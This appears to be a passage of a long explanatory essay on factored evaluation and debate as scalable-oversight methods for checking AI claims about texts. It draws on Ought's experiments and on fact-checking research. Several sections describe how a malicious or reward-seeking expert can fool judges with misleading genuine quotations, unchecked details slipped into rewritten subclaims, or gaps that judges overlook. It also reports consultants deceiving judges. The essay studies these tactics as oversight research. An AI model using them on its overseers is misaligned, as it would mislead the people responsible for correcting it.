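# Checking AI Claims About Texts by Dividing the Work Among Human Judges

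## Why check a claim in pieces

Factored evaluation divides the work of checking a claim among several people, each of whom judges one small step of the argument and sees little else. Suppose a language model reads a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British Second World War plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice, and reports that the plan could have worked. The person who has to decide whether to accept the report has never heard of the project and can read only a few hundred characters of the article. That is enough to judge whether one quotation supports one point, but far too little to judge whether the whole report is right.

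The article is an example from Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the non-profit research group that ran the first experiments with the method. Ought separated tasks with an easy test of success from tasks without one. Anyone can tell who won a game of Go by counting territory, or whether Bob bought a book by asking if he paid. It is harder to tell whether the book will help Bob, because working out what "help" means is part of the task. Someone who asks an expert such an open-ended question can rarely wait for the outcome, which may take years to show. They also cannot retrace all of the expert's reasoning, because they asked the expert for knowledge they lack.

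Ought proposed breaking a question into smaller ones until a person can check the answers. Suppose one expert recommends laser eye surgery and another advises against it. A layperson cannot tell who is right, and cannot easily tell which of two lists of relevant factors is better. But they can check which factors are mentioned in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and in the latest clinical trial. Those answers help them choose the better list, which then helps them choose between the recommendations.

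### Scalable oversight

Factored evaluation is one proposal for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves. The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where the problem was that people lacked time to check everything. A designer might want to train a cleaning robot on how happy a user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The robot can pass that check and still clean badly.

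Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize skill instead, describing the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that a task requires. An overseer checking a claim about a long document may lack either the time to read the document or the skill to understand it.

The shortage of time looks more pressing at present. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report AI writing 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They know of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so these methods remain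 research proposals.

Cost is one obstacle. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that even a reliable way of judging an AI system's actions would be too expensive to apply to all of them, and that developers would hand much of the work to cheaper AI judges, which make more mistakes. Dividing a check among many people does not reduce the cost. Ought therefore planned to study the procedure with people and then automate their work, with models eventually supplying the answers, the subquestions and the verdicts.

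### Why a proof checker cannot do the job

Computer proof checkers already verify some very long arguments. They confirm that each line of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the whole proof to trust it. To check a claim about the meaning of a text this way, someone would first have to translate both the text and the claim into the formal language, and whether that translation is faithful is the question in dispute.

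In Ought's (2020) film-review experiment, an expert claimed that, according to a review, a film features a group of high-school activists, and quoted the reviewer's phrases "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats" as support. A program can confirm that both quotations are genuine by matching strings, but the claim is false. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as remarks scattered through the rest of the review show, including one that a member of the group has finished college. No rule of inference can get from "kids" to this meaning, so checking the claim requires a reader with enough of the context.

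In a list of reasons to doubt its own proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) notes that a judge can verify the steps of a mechanical argument without understanding its concepts. For example, a person who knows no category theory, a branch of mathematics, can still see that a statement about "free functors" follows from three others. But ordinary reasoning "routinely requires working with complex concepts in ways that we cannot formalize". When an AI makes a claim about a text, a program can therefore check the quotations, but a reader still has to judge what they mean.

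### Judges and experts

The judge decides which answer to accept, but has not read the whole text or lacks the knowledge to assess it alone. The experts have read the text, and they argue to the judge. An honest expert defends the true answer, while a malicious expert tries to get a false one accepted.

Ought asked its audience to imagine experts who care only about the score their answers receive, whether that score is money paid to a person or a reward signal used to train a model. Such an expert will mislead whenever misleading scores better than telling the truth, so it can act as the malicious expert without hating its users. The designers must therefore arrange the judging so that honest answers score best.

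In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before one judge. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran each consultancy once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so their judges could not simply trust the consultant. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a comparison for debate. It resembles the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, where nobody argues the other side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) illustrates the risk in that practice, since human consultants who had to defend a false answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

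### From sharing out a task to sharing out the check

Factored evaluation grew out of a broader idea that Ought called factored cognition. In 2018 Ought was asking whether a group could answer hard questions if each member did a small piece of the thinking and did not "know the big picture". *Factored Cognition* illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and you can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy has 15 minutes by its own clock, but you get its reply immediately. If every copy also has 100 assistants, you have 10,100 helpers in total. Which questions could such an organisation answer, and which could it not answer however large it grew?

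AI researchers were interested in dividing work this way because it could help train models. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had proposed iterated amplification, a method that builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems. If people could do difficult work in small recorded pieces, a model could learn to do each piece, and many copies of the model could then do the work together.

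In early trials towards the end of 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. In most sessions, participants had 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. In a parallel series, people worked on mathematical programming puzzles in relay, spending ten minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved 4. Ought regarded both series as practice in running experiments and drew no firm conclusion about whether the idea could work.

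In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants split up a task in order to complete it, which it called factored generation, to having them split up the evaluation of finished answers, or factored evaluation. In Ought's example, a participant in factored generation receives the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and has to return a list. In factored evaluation, the participant receives two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and has to say which is better.

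Ought gave four reasons, which are not equally strong. If experts can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them and look only for a way to tell their good answers from their bad ones. Rebuilding their ability out of 90-second fragments would be wasted effort. The same is true of a model that developers have trained directly on a whole task. This argument remains convincing because models now produce fluent answers about long texts by themselves, and the open question is whether to believe them.

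Ought also argued that checking is often easier than doing. For example, filling in a Sudoku grid may take an hour, while confirming a finished one takes a minute. Claims about an author's attitude have no explicit rules like Sudoku's, so it is only a hypothesis that they are also easier to check than to make. Much of the later experimental work in effect tests this hypothesis. Khan and colleagues point out that even judging a criticism of an answer can be hard, in which case the judge may need a criticism of the criticism.

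Factored generation also required a lot of work, because any interesting task broke up into an enormous tree of subtasks. One remedy was to have a well-informed person answer the easy branches so that everyone else could work on the hard ones. If an adversary then picks the branches, and wins by finding one where the division of labour fails, the method is close to factored evaluation. This shows that the two methods are similar more than it shows that evaluation takes less work. Trees also grew large after the switch to evaluation, and one ran for more than two months without reaching an answer.

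The remaining reason is that training a model requires some measure of how bad its mistakes are, and factored evaluation provides one directly. Factored generation produces demonstrations, which are records of people doing the work properly. A model that cannot copy them exactly will differ from them somewhere, and the demonstrations don't show which differences matter. For example, if the demonstrated answer for "The dog chased the cat" is "dog, cat", one model might return "dog" and another "dog, chased, cat". In factored evaluation, a judge who prefers one of these answers to the other has produced a reward that can be used for training. Ought still considered generation useful and expected working systems to combine the two.

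### One judge for everything, or one for each step

The year before Ought had experts argue against each other in front of a person who knows less, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a game for training AI systems. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

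A debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument. In an example from the 2018 proposal, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. Nobody brings up the beaches or the temperature. If both agents are strong, each attacks the other's case where it is weakest, so an answer that survives the attack probably has no worse flaw elsewhere. (Irving and colleagues supported this reasoning with results from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute.)

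Ought (2020) named what each judge sees as the main difference between factored evaluation and debate. A debate judge usually looks at the entire exchange before declaring a winner, whereas each judge in Ought's experiment saw one step without the others. One judge might read a subclaim, which is a smaller claim supporting the overall claim (the root claim), together with the quotations for and against it. Another would assume that the subclaims were true and say how likely they made the root claim.

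Checking a claim in pieces is attractive because, with separate judges for separate steps, an argument can in principle be far longer than any one judge could read. When one judge has to take in the whole exchange, the experts can include only as much as that judge can manage. Khan and colleagues capped their transcripts at 900 words, for stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

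Dividing the work leaves each judge with less context. A person who sees only "rich kids" and "slumming brats" has little reason to doubt that the activists are at school, and the facts that would correct this impression are spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters. Irving and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem when they imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who could follow only three at a time. They argued that such a judge could in theory still reach the right verdict, but they thought that in practice people with so narrow a view might be weaker judges or make more errors, and they left the question to be tested by experiment.

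### People in the place of models

When Ought ran its experiments, no model could play the expert, so people wrote the answers and arguments, both honest and malicious. Ought's attempt at automation in 2019 used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from that year, to break compound questions into parts and look the parts up on Google. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly. Ought asked its audience to think of the two competing answers as samples from a language model, and of the judge's choice as the reward that would train it.

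People also had to simulate the gap in ability between an advanced system and its overseer. Irving and colleagues had suggested using a difference in knowledge instead of a difference in reasoning ability. Experts read a text that the judge cannot see, as in Ought's 2019 question game, which allowed each judge 650 characters. This substitution is reasonable but incomplete, because an expert who has read an article knows more than the judge but reasons no better. A system that also reasoned better might use arguments that the judge could not follow even with the article available. A method that fails against experts who have read the text will probably fail against such a system, but success against them is much weaker evidence that it would work against the system.

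The 2023 experiments that recorded the 40% rate of deception also used AI consultants, whose lies were easier to catch than those of human experts. Judges' verdicts were correct 87% of the time when the AI was lying and 74% when it was honest, because those models lied so clumsily that judges could tell. It would be rash to expect current models to lie as badly.

Later studies put models in the expert's role. Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that their human judges could not read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert and 507 people as judges. It relied on scientific and technical topics that few members of the public know well, rather than on hidden text. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, and their judges read whole exchanges, so the results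 are evidence about how people fare against models that argue. The evidence about what happens when nobody sees more than one step comes from Ought's experiments, in which every expert was a person.

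## Splitting a claim into steps

Before separate judges can check a claim, someone has to divide it. In the film-review experiment, Ought had experts divide claims by building claim trees. Each tree has the root claim at the top, subclaims below it, and supporting quotations below each subclaim. A second expert adds rebuttals, which in that experiment also had to be quotations. A step is one link in the tree, either from quotations to a subclaim or from subclaims to the root claim.

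A tree's depth is the number of levels of support under the root claim. A tree of depth 0 has only the root claim. At depth 1, quotations support the root claim directly, so the tree has one step. Depth 2 adds a layer of subclaims between the root claim and the quotations, and deeper trees add more layers. The number of steps grows quickly with depth. If claims are split into three subclaims each, a tree of depth 2 has 1 + 3 = 4 steps, and a tree of depth 5, which Ought hoped to reach eventually, has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121.

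### One claim at three depths

Suppose a newspaper prints this (invented) letter from someone who lives across an estuary from the nearest hospital:

> The Skerrow ferry made its last crossing a week ago, and the council has given us a bus instead. The bus is punctual and costs half as much. It also takes fifty minutes to reach a hospital that we can see from the old jetty, eleven minutes across the water. Councillor Dunmore calls this progress. My neighbour, who is eighty-one and goes for dialysis three times a week, has another word for it. They tell us the ferry lost money every year. So did the library, the swimming pool and the lifeboat, and nobody has yet offered to replace the lifeboat with a bus.

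An AI system reports that the letter's writer thinks the council should have kept the ferry. This is the root claim. It is true, although the letter never states it outright. The table lists everything each judge would see.

| Judge | Claim to judge | Support | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | The writer thinks the council should have kept the ferry. | None | None |
| Depth 1 | The writer thinks the council should have kept the ferry. | "It also takes fifty minutes to reach a hospital that we can see from the old jetty"; "nobody has yet offered to replace the lifeboat with a bus" | "The bus is punctual and costs half as much" |
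| Depth 2, first subclaim | The writer thinks the bus serves hospital patients worse than the ferry did. | "It also takes fifty minutes to reach a hospital"; "eleven minutes across the water" | "The bus is punctual and costs half as much" |
| Depth 2, second subclaim | The writer thinks the ferry's losses were a poor reason to close it. | "So did the library, the swimming pool and the lifeboat" | "The ferry, they tell us, lost money every year" |
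| Depth 2, root claim | The writer thinks the council should have kept the ferry. | Both subclaims, which the judge must assume are true | "The bus is punctual and costs half as much" |

The judge at depth 0 can only guess, perhaps reasoning that people write to newspapers to complain. At depth 1 the judge must both recognize the lifeboat remark as a joke at the council's expense and weigh it against the cheaper fare. Depth 2 splits these jobs between judges. Ought asked its subclaim judges, "Given these quotes, how likely is the subclaim to be true?" The judge at the top takes the subclaims as given, so they don't see the lifeboat remark or need to.

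Even in a letter this short, the separation makes sarcasm harder to recognize, because the sarcasm builds up over several sentences and no judge reads more than two or three fragments. The judge of the second subclaim knows what the library, the pool and the lifeboat also did only because they see the rebuttal.

### What a good split needs

The subclaims should together imply the root claim. The two about the ferry nearly do, but the writer might still accept some other reason for the closure, such as a rotten hull. An expert could add a third subclaim, that the writer accepts no other reason. A judge could not check this one in the usual way, because no quotation can show that a letter lacks something. Instead, the opposing expert can search for a counterexample, and a failed search counts as evidence for the subclaim. Gaps like this are easy to miss, and some of Ought's judges accepted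 subclaims that did not fully imply the root claim.

Automated fact-checking mostly avoids the problem by splitting a claim into parts that restate it. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a claim that the International Olympic Committee organises the Summer Olympics and the Paralympic Games, was founded in 1894 and is based in Lausanne. The claim splits into four subclaims, and only the one about the Paralympics is false. A single verdict on the whole claim would not show which part is wrong.

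Mitra and colleagues also list what can go wrong. A subclaim may contain several facts, so a judge's rejection does not show which one is wrong. It may also be unclear on its own, like "The school's nickname is Bearcats" without the sentence that names the school. The set of subclaims may leave out part of the claim or add something to it. For example, splitting a forecast that sales will reach 30 million *if* growth stays the same might produce the subclaim that growth stays the same, which nobody asserted. Repetition can also distort the result, because one error in three subclaims looks like three errors. When Mitra and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 split 733 claims, both models scored about 2.9 out of 3 for covering the whole claim but less than 1.9 for keeping to one fact per subclaim.

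Restating a claim in parts works only if the claim implies nothing beyond what it states. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, found that political claims often imply more. One Facebook post stated that Nancy Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order on electric vehicles. The purchase and the date are easy to turn into questions, but the post was insinuating insider trading. Another claim compared correct figures from different periods, and professional fact-checkers rated it half-true.

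Chen and colleagues paid eight annotators to read the fact-checkers' explanations for 1,200 such claims and write down the yes-or-no questions the explanations answered. They then trained a language model to produce the questions from the claim alone. On a sample of 50 claims, it recovered 74% of the questions that followed from the wording but only 18% of the implied ones. When also given the explanation, the same kind of model recovered 95% of the former and 50% of the latter. Current models would surely do better, but the improvement from adding the explanation is still a good reason to leave the splitting to an expert who has read the text, as Ought did.

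### Making a subclaim stand alone

A judge who sees only one step cannot tell what "he" or "the school" refers to, so someone has to rewrite each subclaim to make sense by itself. The added words can carry claims of their own. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a machine-written biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The subclaim "He was a director" is true, but its rewritten version, "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", is false, so a correct fact is judged false because of an error in a neighbouring claim. In another biography, the rewriting gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera the legal name of a different wrestler, which made the uncontroversial subclaim that he began his wrestling career fail too.

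Wanner and colleagues measured how often rewriting a subclaim changes its verdict. They had a program check each subclaim from biographies written by 12 language models against Wikipedia, first in its bare form and then rewritten. About 16% of the verdicts changed from false to true and 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun, so the program had probably rejected many of these subclaims only because it could not identify the person they were about. The researchers then gave the program both versions and had it judge the bare one, using the other as context. Changes to true stayed at about 16%, while changes to false fell to 0.5%. These figures don't show how many of the new verdicts were right, but providing both versions takes little extra effort and would work with human judges as well.

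Added information can do more harm in a claim tree than in a list of facts. Suppose an expert rewrites "It takes fifty minutes" as "The bus that the council forced on unwilling residents takes fifty minutes to reach the hospital". The judge of this subclaim sees a quotation about the journey time and accepts the subclaim. The judge at the top then has to assume that the whole sentence is true, including the part about the council forcing the bus on unwilling residents, which nobody has checked. A malicious expert could add such a detail on purpose.

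Questions can also contain hidden assumptions. Asking which Bollywood film won the Oscar in 1928 assumes that there was an Oscar that year, but the first ceremony took place in 1929. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) had a model rewrite such questions to ask about each assumption separately. They compared this with ordinary splitting in nine combinations of dataset and prompt. Accuracy rose in six, by about one percentage point at most, stayed the same in one and fell in two. The initial splitting of the claim into questions had usually helped more.

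Sometimes the rewriting loses a word that matters. In the health study *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts inspected 469 facts that a model had extracted from 200 sentences of medical conclusions, and rated 96.4% as faithful. In one of the failures, the extracted fact dropped the qualification "some studies" from a source's statement that melatonin reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy. If errors occur independently at a rate of 3.6%, a tree with 20 subclaims has about an even chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.964²⁰ ≈ 0.52).

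### When splitting helps an automatic checker

Many fact-checking programs use a method called decompose-then-verify, which splits a text into subclaims, looks up evidence for each, judges each one and combines the results. By 2024, some studies had found that splitting improved accuracy and others that it reduced it. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to the strength of the checker, the model that judges the subclaims. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting method raised a weak checker's balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% and lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. (Balanced accuracy gives true and false claims equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.) Smaller pieces are easier to judge, which helps a weak checker most. But each extra piece adds a chance of losing context, changing the meaning or fetching the wrong evidence, and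 a strong checker gains too little from the easier pieces to offset these errors.

The finest split is therefore not always the best. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that the best size of subclaim depended on the checker. One checker was most confident when a subclaim contained two facts, for instance that a surfer injured his head in 2015 and had to stop surfing for a while. Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide when to stop splitting, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. This raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting. The best size of step may well vary among human judges too.

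In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) looked at the evidence that accompanies each piece of a claim. They collected 399 complex rumours that circulated on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles published within two days of each event. A language model split the rumours into 1,169 subclaims, which the researchers checked by hand. Three doctoral students then labelled every subclaim as true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label.

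A second model, Qwen3-14B, classified rumours as true or false. The test left out rumours that nobody could settle. The model received either the whole rumour with all the evidence or the subclaims. Each subclaim came with either all the evidence or only the sentences marked for it. Some conditions also included verdicts on the subclaims, either the students' or those predicted in another run. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts performance on true and false rumours equally.

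| Verdicts supplied with the subclaims | All evidence repeated | Matching evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| The students' verdicts | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.434 | 0.596 |

The unsplit rumour scored 0.564. Splitting it produced a statistically significant gain only when each subclaim came with its own evidence and a correct verdict. Matching evidence without verdicts (the middle row) gave a lower score than leaving the rumour whole, which complicates Akhter and colleagues' emphasis on matching evidence. Repeating all the evidence also failed to help on two other datasets, where the model received no verdicts. On one, which covers many subjects, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.688, and on the other, a set of claims about COVID-19, it barely changed.

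Mistaken verdicts did far more damage when all the evidence was repeated. The researchers also argue that a checker should answer "unverified" when in doubt, because a wrong verdict misleads the next stage more than a missing one. Their figures only weakly support this. A more cautious checker abstained on 35% of subclaims, compared with 16% for Qwen, but it led to a final score of 0.584 with matching evidence, slightly below Qwen's 0.596, and its results varied widely between runs.

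In Ought's arrangement, as in the most successful condition, each subclaim has its own quotations. Ought also asks the judge at the top to treat the subclaims as true, although in practice some of them will be false. Unlike any single judge in factored evaluation, Qwen read all the subclaims and their evidence together before deciding.

### People who check part by part

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) supervised a model in pieces on a large scale. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by first summarising short sections, then summarising those summaries, and so on up to the complete book. Human labellers could rate the results quickly without having read the novels, because they couldref to summaries of the parts instead of the text. The finished summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human ones. Also,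 someone who compares a summary only with the summaries it was made from cannot notice a plot point that all of those left out.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) shows how reliably people judge the parts. GPT-5.5 divided news summaries into short, self-contained sentences and compared each with the original article, and people then checked its work. Two annotators who had the article independently labelled 269 sentences and still disagreed on 13% of them. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.67.

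Crowd workers can do much worse. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), 124 of them marked the exact words they thought were wrong in 496 short summaries. Experts re-examined 20 markings of each of three error types and found no error in slightly over half of them. These workers had to find the mistakes themselves, which is harder than judging a sentence that someone else has picked out. Still, false alarms are a serious problem for any method that rejects a claim when one of its parts fails. Judging a larger unit as a whole isn't safe either, because a single verdict can hide a false part among true ones. *Averaging Bias* (2026) raises this problem about human labels for whole sentences, which it describes in its subtitle as "not locally faithful".

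The material a checker sees also matters. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who checked AI-generated answers using a full PDF, passages retrieved from it, or an AI-written explanation. The passages and explanations both saved time, but people who read explanations relied more on the answers and were worse at spotting the wrong ones. This supports Ought's choice of quotations as evidence. For more complicated checks, however, the study suggests that people may judge more accurately when they have the whole document, which a judge of one step cannot see.

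### The objection that hard problems do not divide

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that people can divide hard thinking well enough for this approach to matter, though he describes his argument as deliberately one-sided. He expects a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law to produce a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law. He says the same of product designers and engineers. If there were a general way to split such problems between people who each know half, he reasons, companies would have found it by now, because the problem is old and solving it would be profitable.

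An engineer who shares this view describes teams of ten in which everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else. The best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which only someone who understood both would think of. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

Wentworth also points to Ought's programming relay, whose players solved few of their puzzles. A participant told him that players used up their time reading earlier notes, until eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the players had little practice at working this way, and the puzzles would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes, so a ten-minute turn left little time for more than catching up. Ought also did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone.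 At least one defender of the approach had predicted the poor result and expected longer turns to go better.

Other replies argue that a company differs from a group of AI systems because employees have careers and departments to protect, while copies of one model might all just try to answer the question. Wentworth answers that he has seen coordination fail in start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal, because finding out what a colleague knows or needs is hard even when everyone is honest. He is more receptive to the reply that copies of a model have to learn a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to train every employee. He says that if the approach depends on this, testing such procedures with people should be a high priority.

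He grants that markets and production lines divide work well. But he argues that supervising advanced AI would mean dividing nearly every problem that comes up, and that a single indivisible part can make the whole attempt fail. This objection is strongest against factored generation. In factored evaluation, the expert has already done the thinking that can't be divided, and the remaining task is to find a tree for the finished claim in which a judge can verify every step.

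Some true claims may have no such tree of a manageable size. For example, a reviewer can spend two paragraphs making a film sound wonderful without saying so in any one sentence, and a few short quotations will not convey the effect. The honest expert then loses, and the method rejects a true claim. An overseer may be able to tolerate that, but false claims whose refutation is too scattered to quote, like the one about the high-school activists, are more dangerous.

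## Experts who argue for and against

A judge who sees only the evidence for a step cannot know what the expert left out. Suppose an expert claims that the writer of the letter about the Skerrow ferry is pleased with the new bus, and quotes "The bus is punctual and costs half as much". The quotation is genuine and seems conclusive. An opposing expert can add that the bus "takes fifty minutes to reach a hospital that we can see from the old jetty", which gives the judge a reason to doubt the claim.

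Factored evaluation gives each step an opponent as well as a defender. The opponent has also read the text and tries to get the step rejected, so they look for whatever the defender would prefer to omit. A defender who expects this has less to gain from a misleading quotation. The drawback is that true claims get an opponent too. The honest expert then defends the claim and the malicious expert attacks it, and the judge does not know which is which.

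Only one agent can win a debate of the kind that Irving and colleagues proposed, so neither gains by helping the other mislead the judge. Ought's early experiments with people rewarded only one side, as its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained in 2019. Ought told one expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but was clearly wrong to anyone who had read the whole article. The malicious expert was rewarded for fooling the judge, but the honest expert had no comparable reward, and Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing". The experiments could therefore test whether honest answers win, but not whether rewarding the winner makes experts honest, which the method would have to achieve with AI systems.

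### The 2019 question game

Ought turned this contest into a game about album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. Under the rules Ought described in 2019, a judge must decide what the reviewer thinks of the album but can read at most 650 characters, or roughly 110 words. An honest expert and a malicious one, who have both read the whole review, each propose an answer. The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing between the two answers.

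The judge can't trust the replies, because the malicious expert answers the questions too. Each question therefore starts a new game, in which both experts answer it and a different judge decides which answer is honest. That judge can also ask questions, which start further games, until some judge picks an answer without asking anything. The earlier judges use the answers that win these smaller games.

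Stuhlmüller illustrated the process with the article on Project Habakkuk. One expert tells the judge that the project had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge then asks how strong this argument is.

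Another judge now considers two new answers, that the argument is strong and that certain claims refute it. This judge asks whether those claims are true and whether, if true, they would refute the argument. By this point, the dispute has narrowed to whether the *MythBusters* team doubted that pykrete would work at full scale. One expert quotes the team's finding that pykrete was bulletproof. The other quotes a passage about how the team built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The judge can see which quotation answers the question without knowing anything else about the project.

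That choice is easy only because both quotations are real. The rules of the Pitchfork game prevented experts from lying about a quotation or its position in the text, and Ought called the quotes "the ground truth anchoring this game". Without this rule, a malicious expert could invent a passage and the honest expert could only deny that it existed. Asking more questions would not help, because the malicious expert could invent more passages in reply.

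The positions of quotations matter because they show how the quotations relate to each other. In the ferry letter, the complaint about the fifty-minute journey comes directly after the praise for the bus. A judge who knows this can see that the writer is contrasting them.

Software can enforce the rule about quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave their debating models and model judges a tool that checks whether a passage occurs in the article. The judge still needs an opponent to supply the context of a misleading passage. The tool is also useless when there is no source text, as in the study's mathematics and logic questions, where the judge has to assess the reasoning without quotations.

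### The tree that never finished

The number of questions in this game grows quickly. If the original judge asks six questions and each of the six new judges asks six more, the experts must answer 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions. A third level would bring the total to 258. In what Ought called an extreme example, participants asked 42 subquestions, and 22 people worked on 195 assignments for over two months. They never answered the original question.

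Ought needed finished trees of subquestions to tell whether a way of questioning the experts worked, so it introduced a version called Most Interesting Branch. In this version, the two experts agree to explore a single path through the questions, and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. With three levels, the judges settle 3 subquestions instead of as many as 258.

The result resembles the single line of argument in Irving and colleagues' debate. It depends on the experts choosing the right path. If they choose the branch where they disagree most, an honest expert can expose the false answer there. But an honest expert who concedes the branch containing the decisive lie will probably lose, even if every judge on the chosen path decides correctly. Ought announced the change without reporting whether it helped honest answers win.

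### Four ways to question the experts

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win the game. Participants developed some interesting tactics, but many were too specific to the game's rules and to Pitchfork reviews to be much use elsewhere. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategies full-time. Its update listed four strategies that participants and staff had devised.

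In Claim Validation, by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into claims. The experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. This makes the dispute more specific, although someone still has to weigh the evidence.

In Liam Donovan's Malicious Credences, the experts themselves give credences, meaning stated probabilities. Each expert says how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead, and provides the evidence that should most help the judge. A malicious expert can report 95% for the false answer, but the replies could still show where the experts disagree. If both give a high probability to one part of an answer, the judge can save the six questions for the other parts.

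Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts how to choose between the answers, and then follow the recommended procedure. The experts know the text, so they can decide how to check it better than the judge can. But the malicious expert also proposes a procedure, and a biased procedure may be harder to recognize than a false statement about an album.

In Saunders's Factored Justification, and in Mati Roy's similar proposal, Factored Explanation, the experts write a complete argument for each answer in advance, arranged in levels and in a standard format. Judges then check both arguments. Nobody has to think of good questions during the game, and the organisers know from the start how much there is to check. The claim trees that Ought tested in its film-review experiment are similar, except that the opposing expert attacks the tree instead of building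 one for a rival answer.

Ought thought all four ideas were promising, but none seemed sufficient on its own. It acknowledged that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably for reading-comprehension questions. It decided that its own staff would design the strategies from then on and test them in smaller stages, starting with single-layer trees.

### Rebuttals made of quotations

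In the film-review experiment, the opposing expert could attack a step only by quoting up to 200 characters of the review. Judges could therefore trust that the material on both sides was genuine, but the expert could not point out that evidence was missing.

One false root claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The supporting expert gave four subclaims:

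- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

None of these connects the reviewer's excitement with the film's politics, though they look like good support. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought explained that the opposing expert could not show this flaw by quoting directly from the review. Under one rule for combining the judges' answers, the method accepted nine false claims, and Ought found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

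Quotation is also a poor way to correct a misleading impression when the relevant context is long. Ought described this problem with probabilities. Let *S* be a false claim, *q* a short quotation that supports it and *t* the whole text. Many of the claims followed this pattern:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

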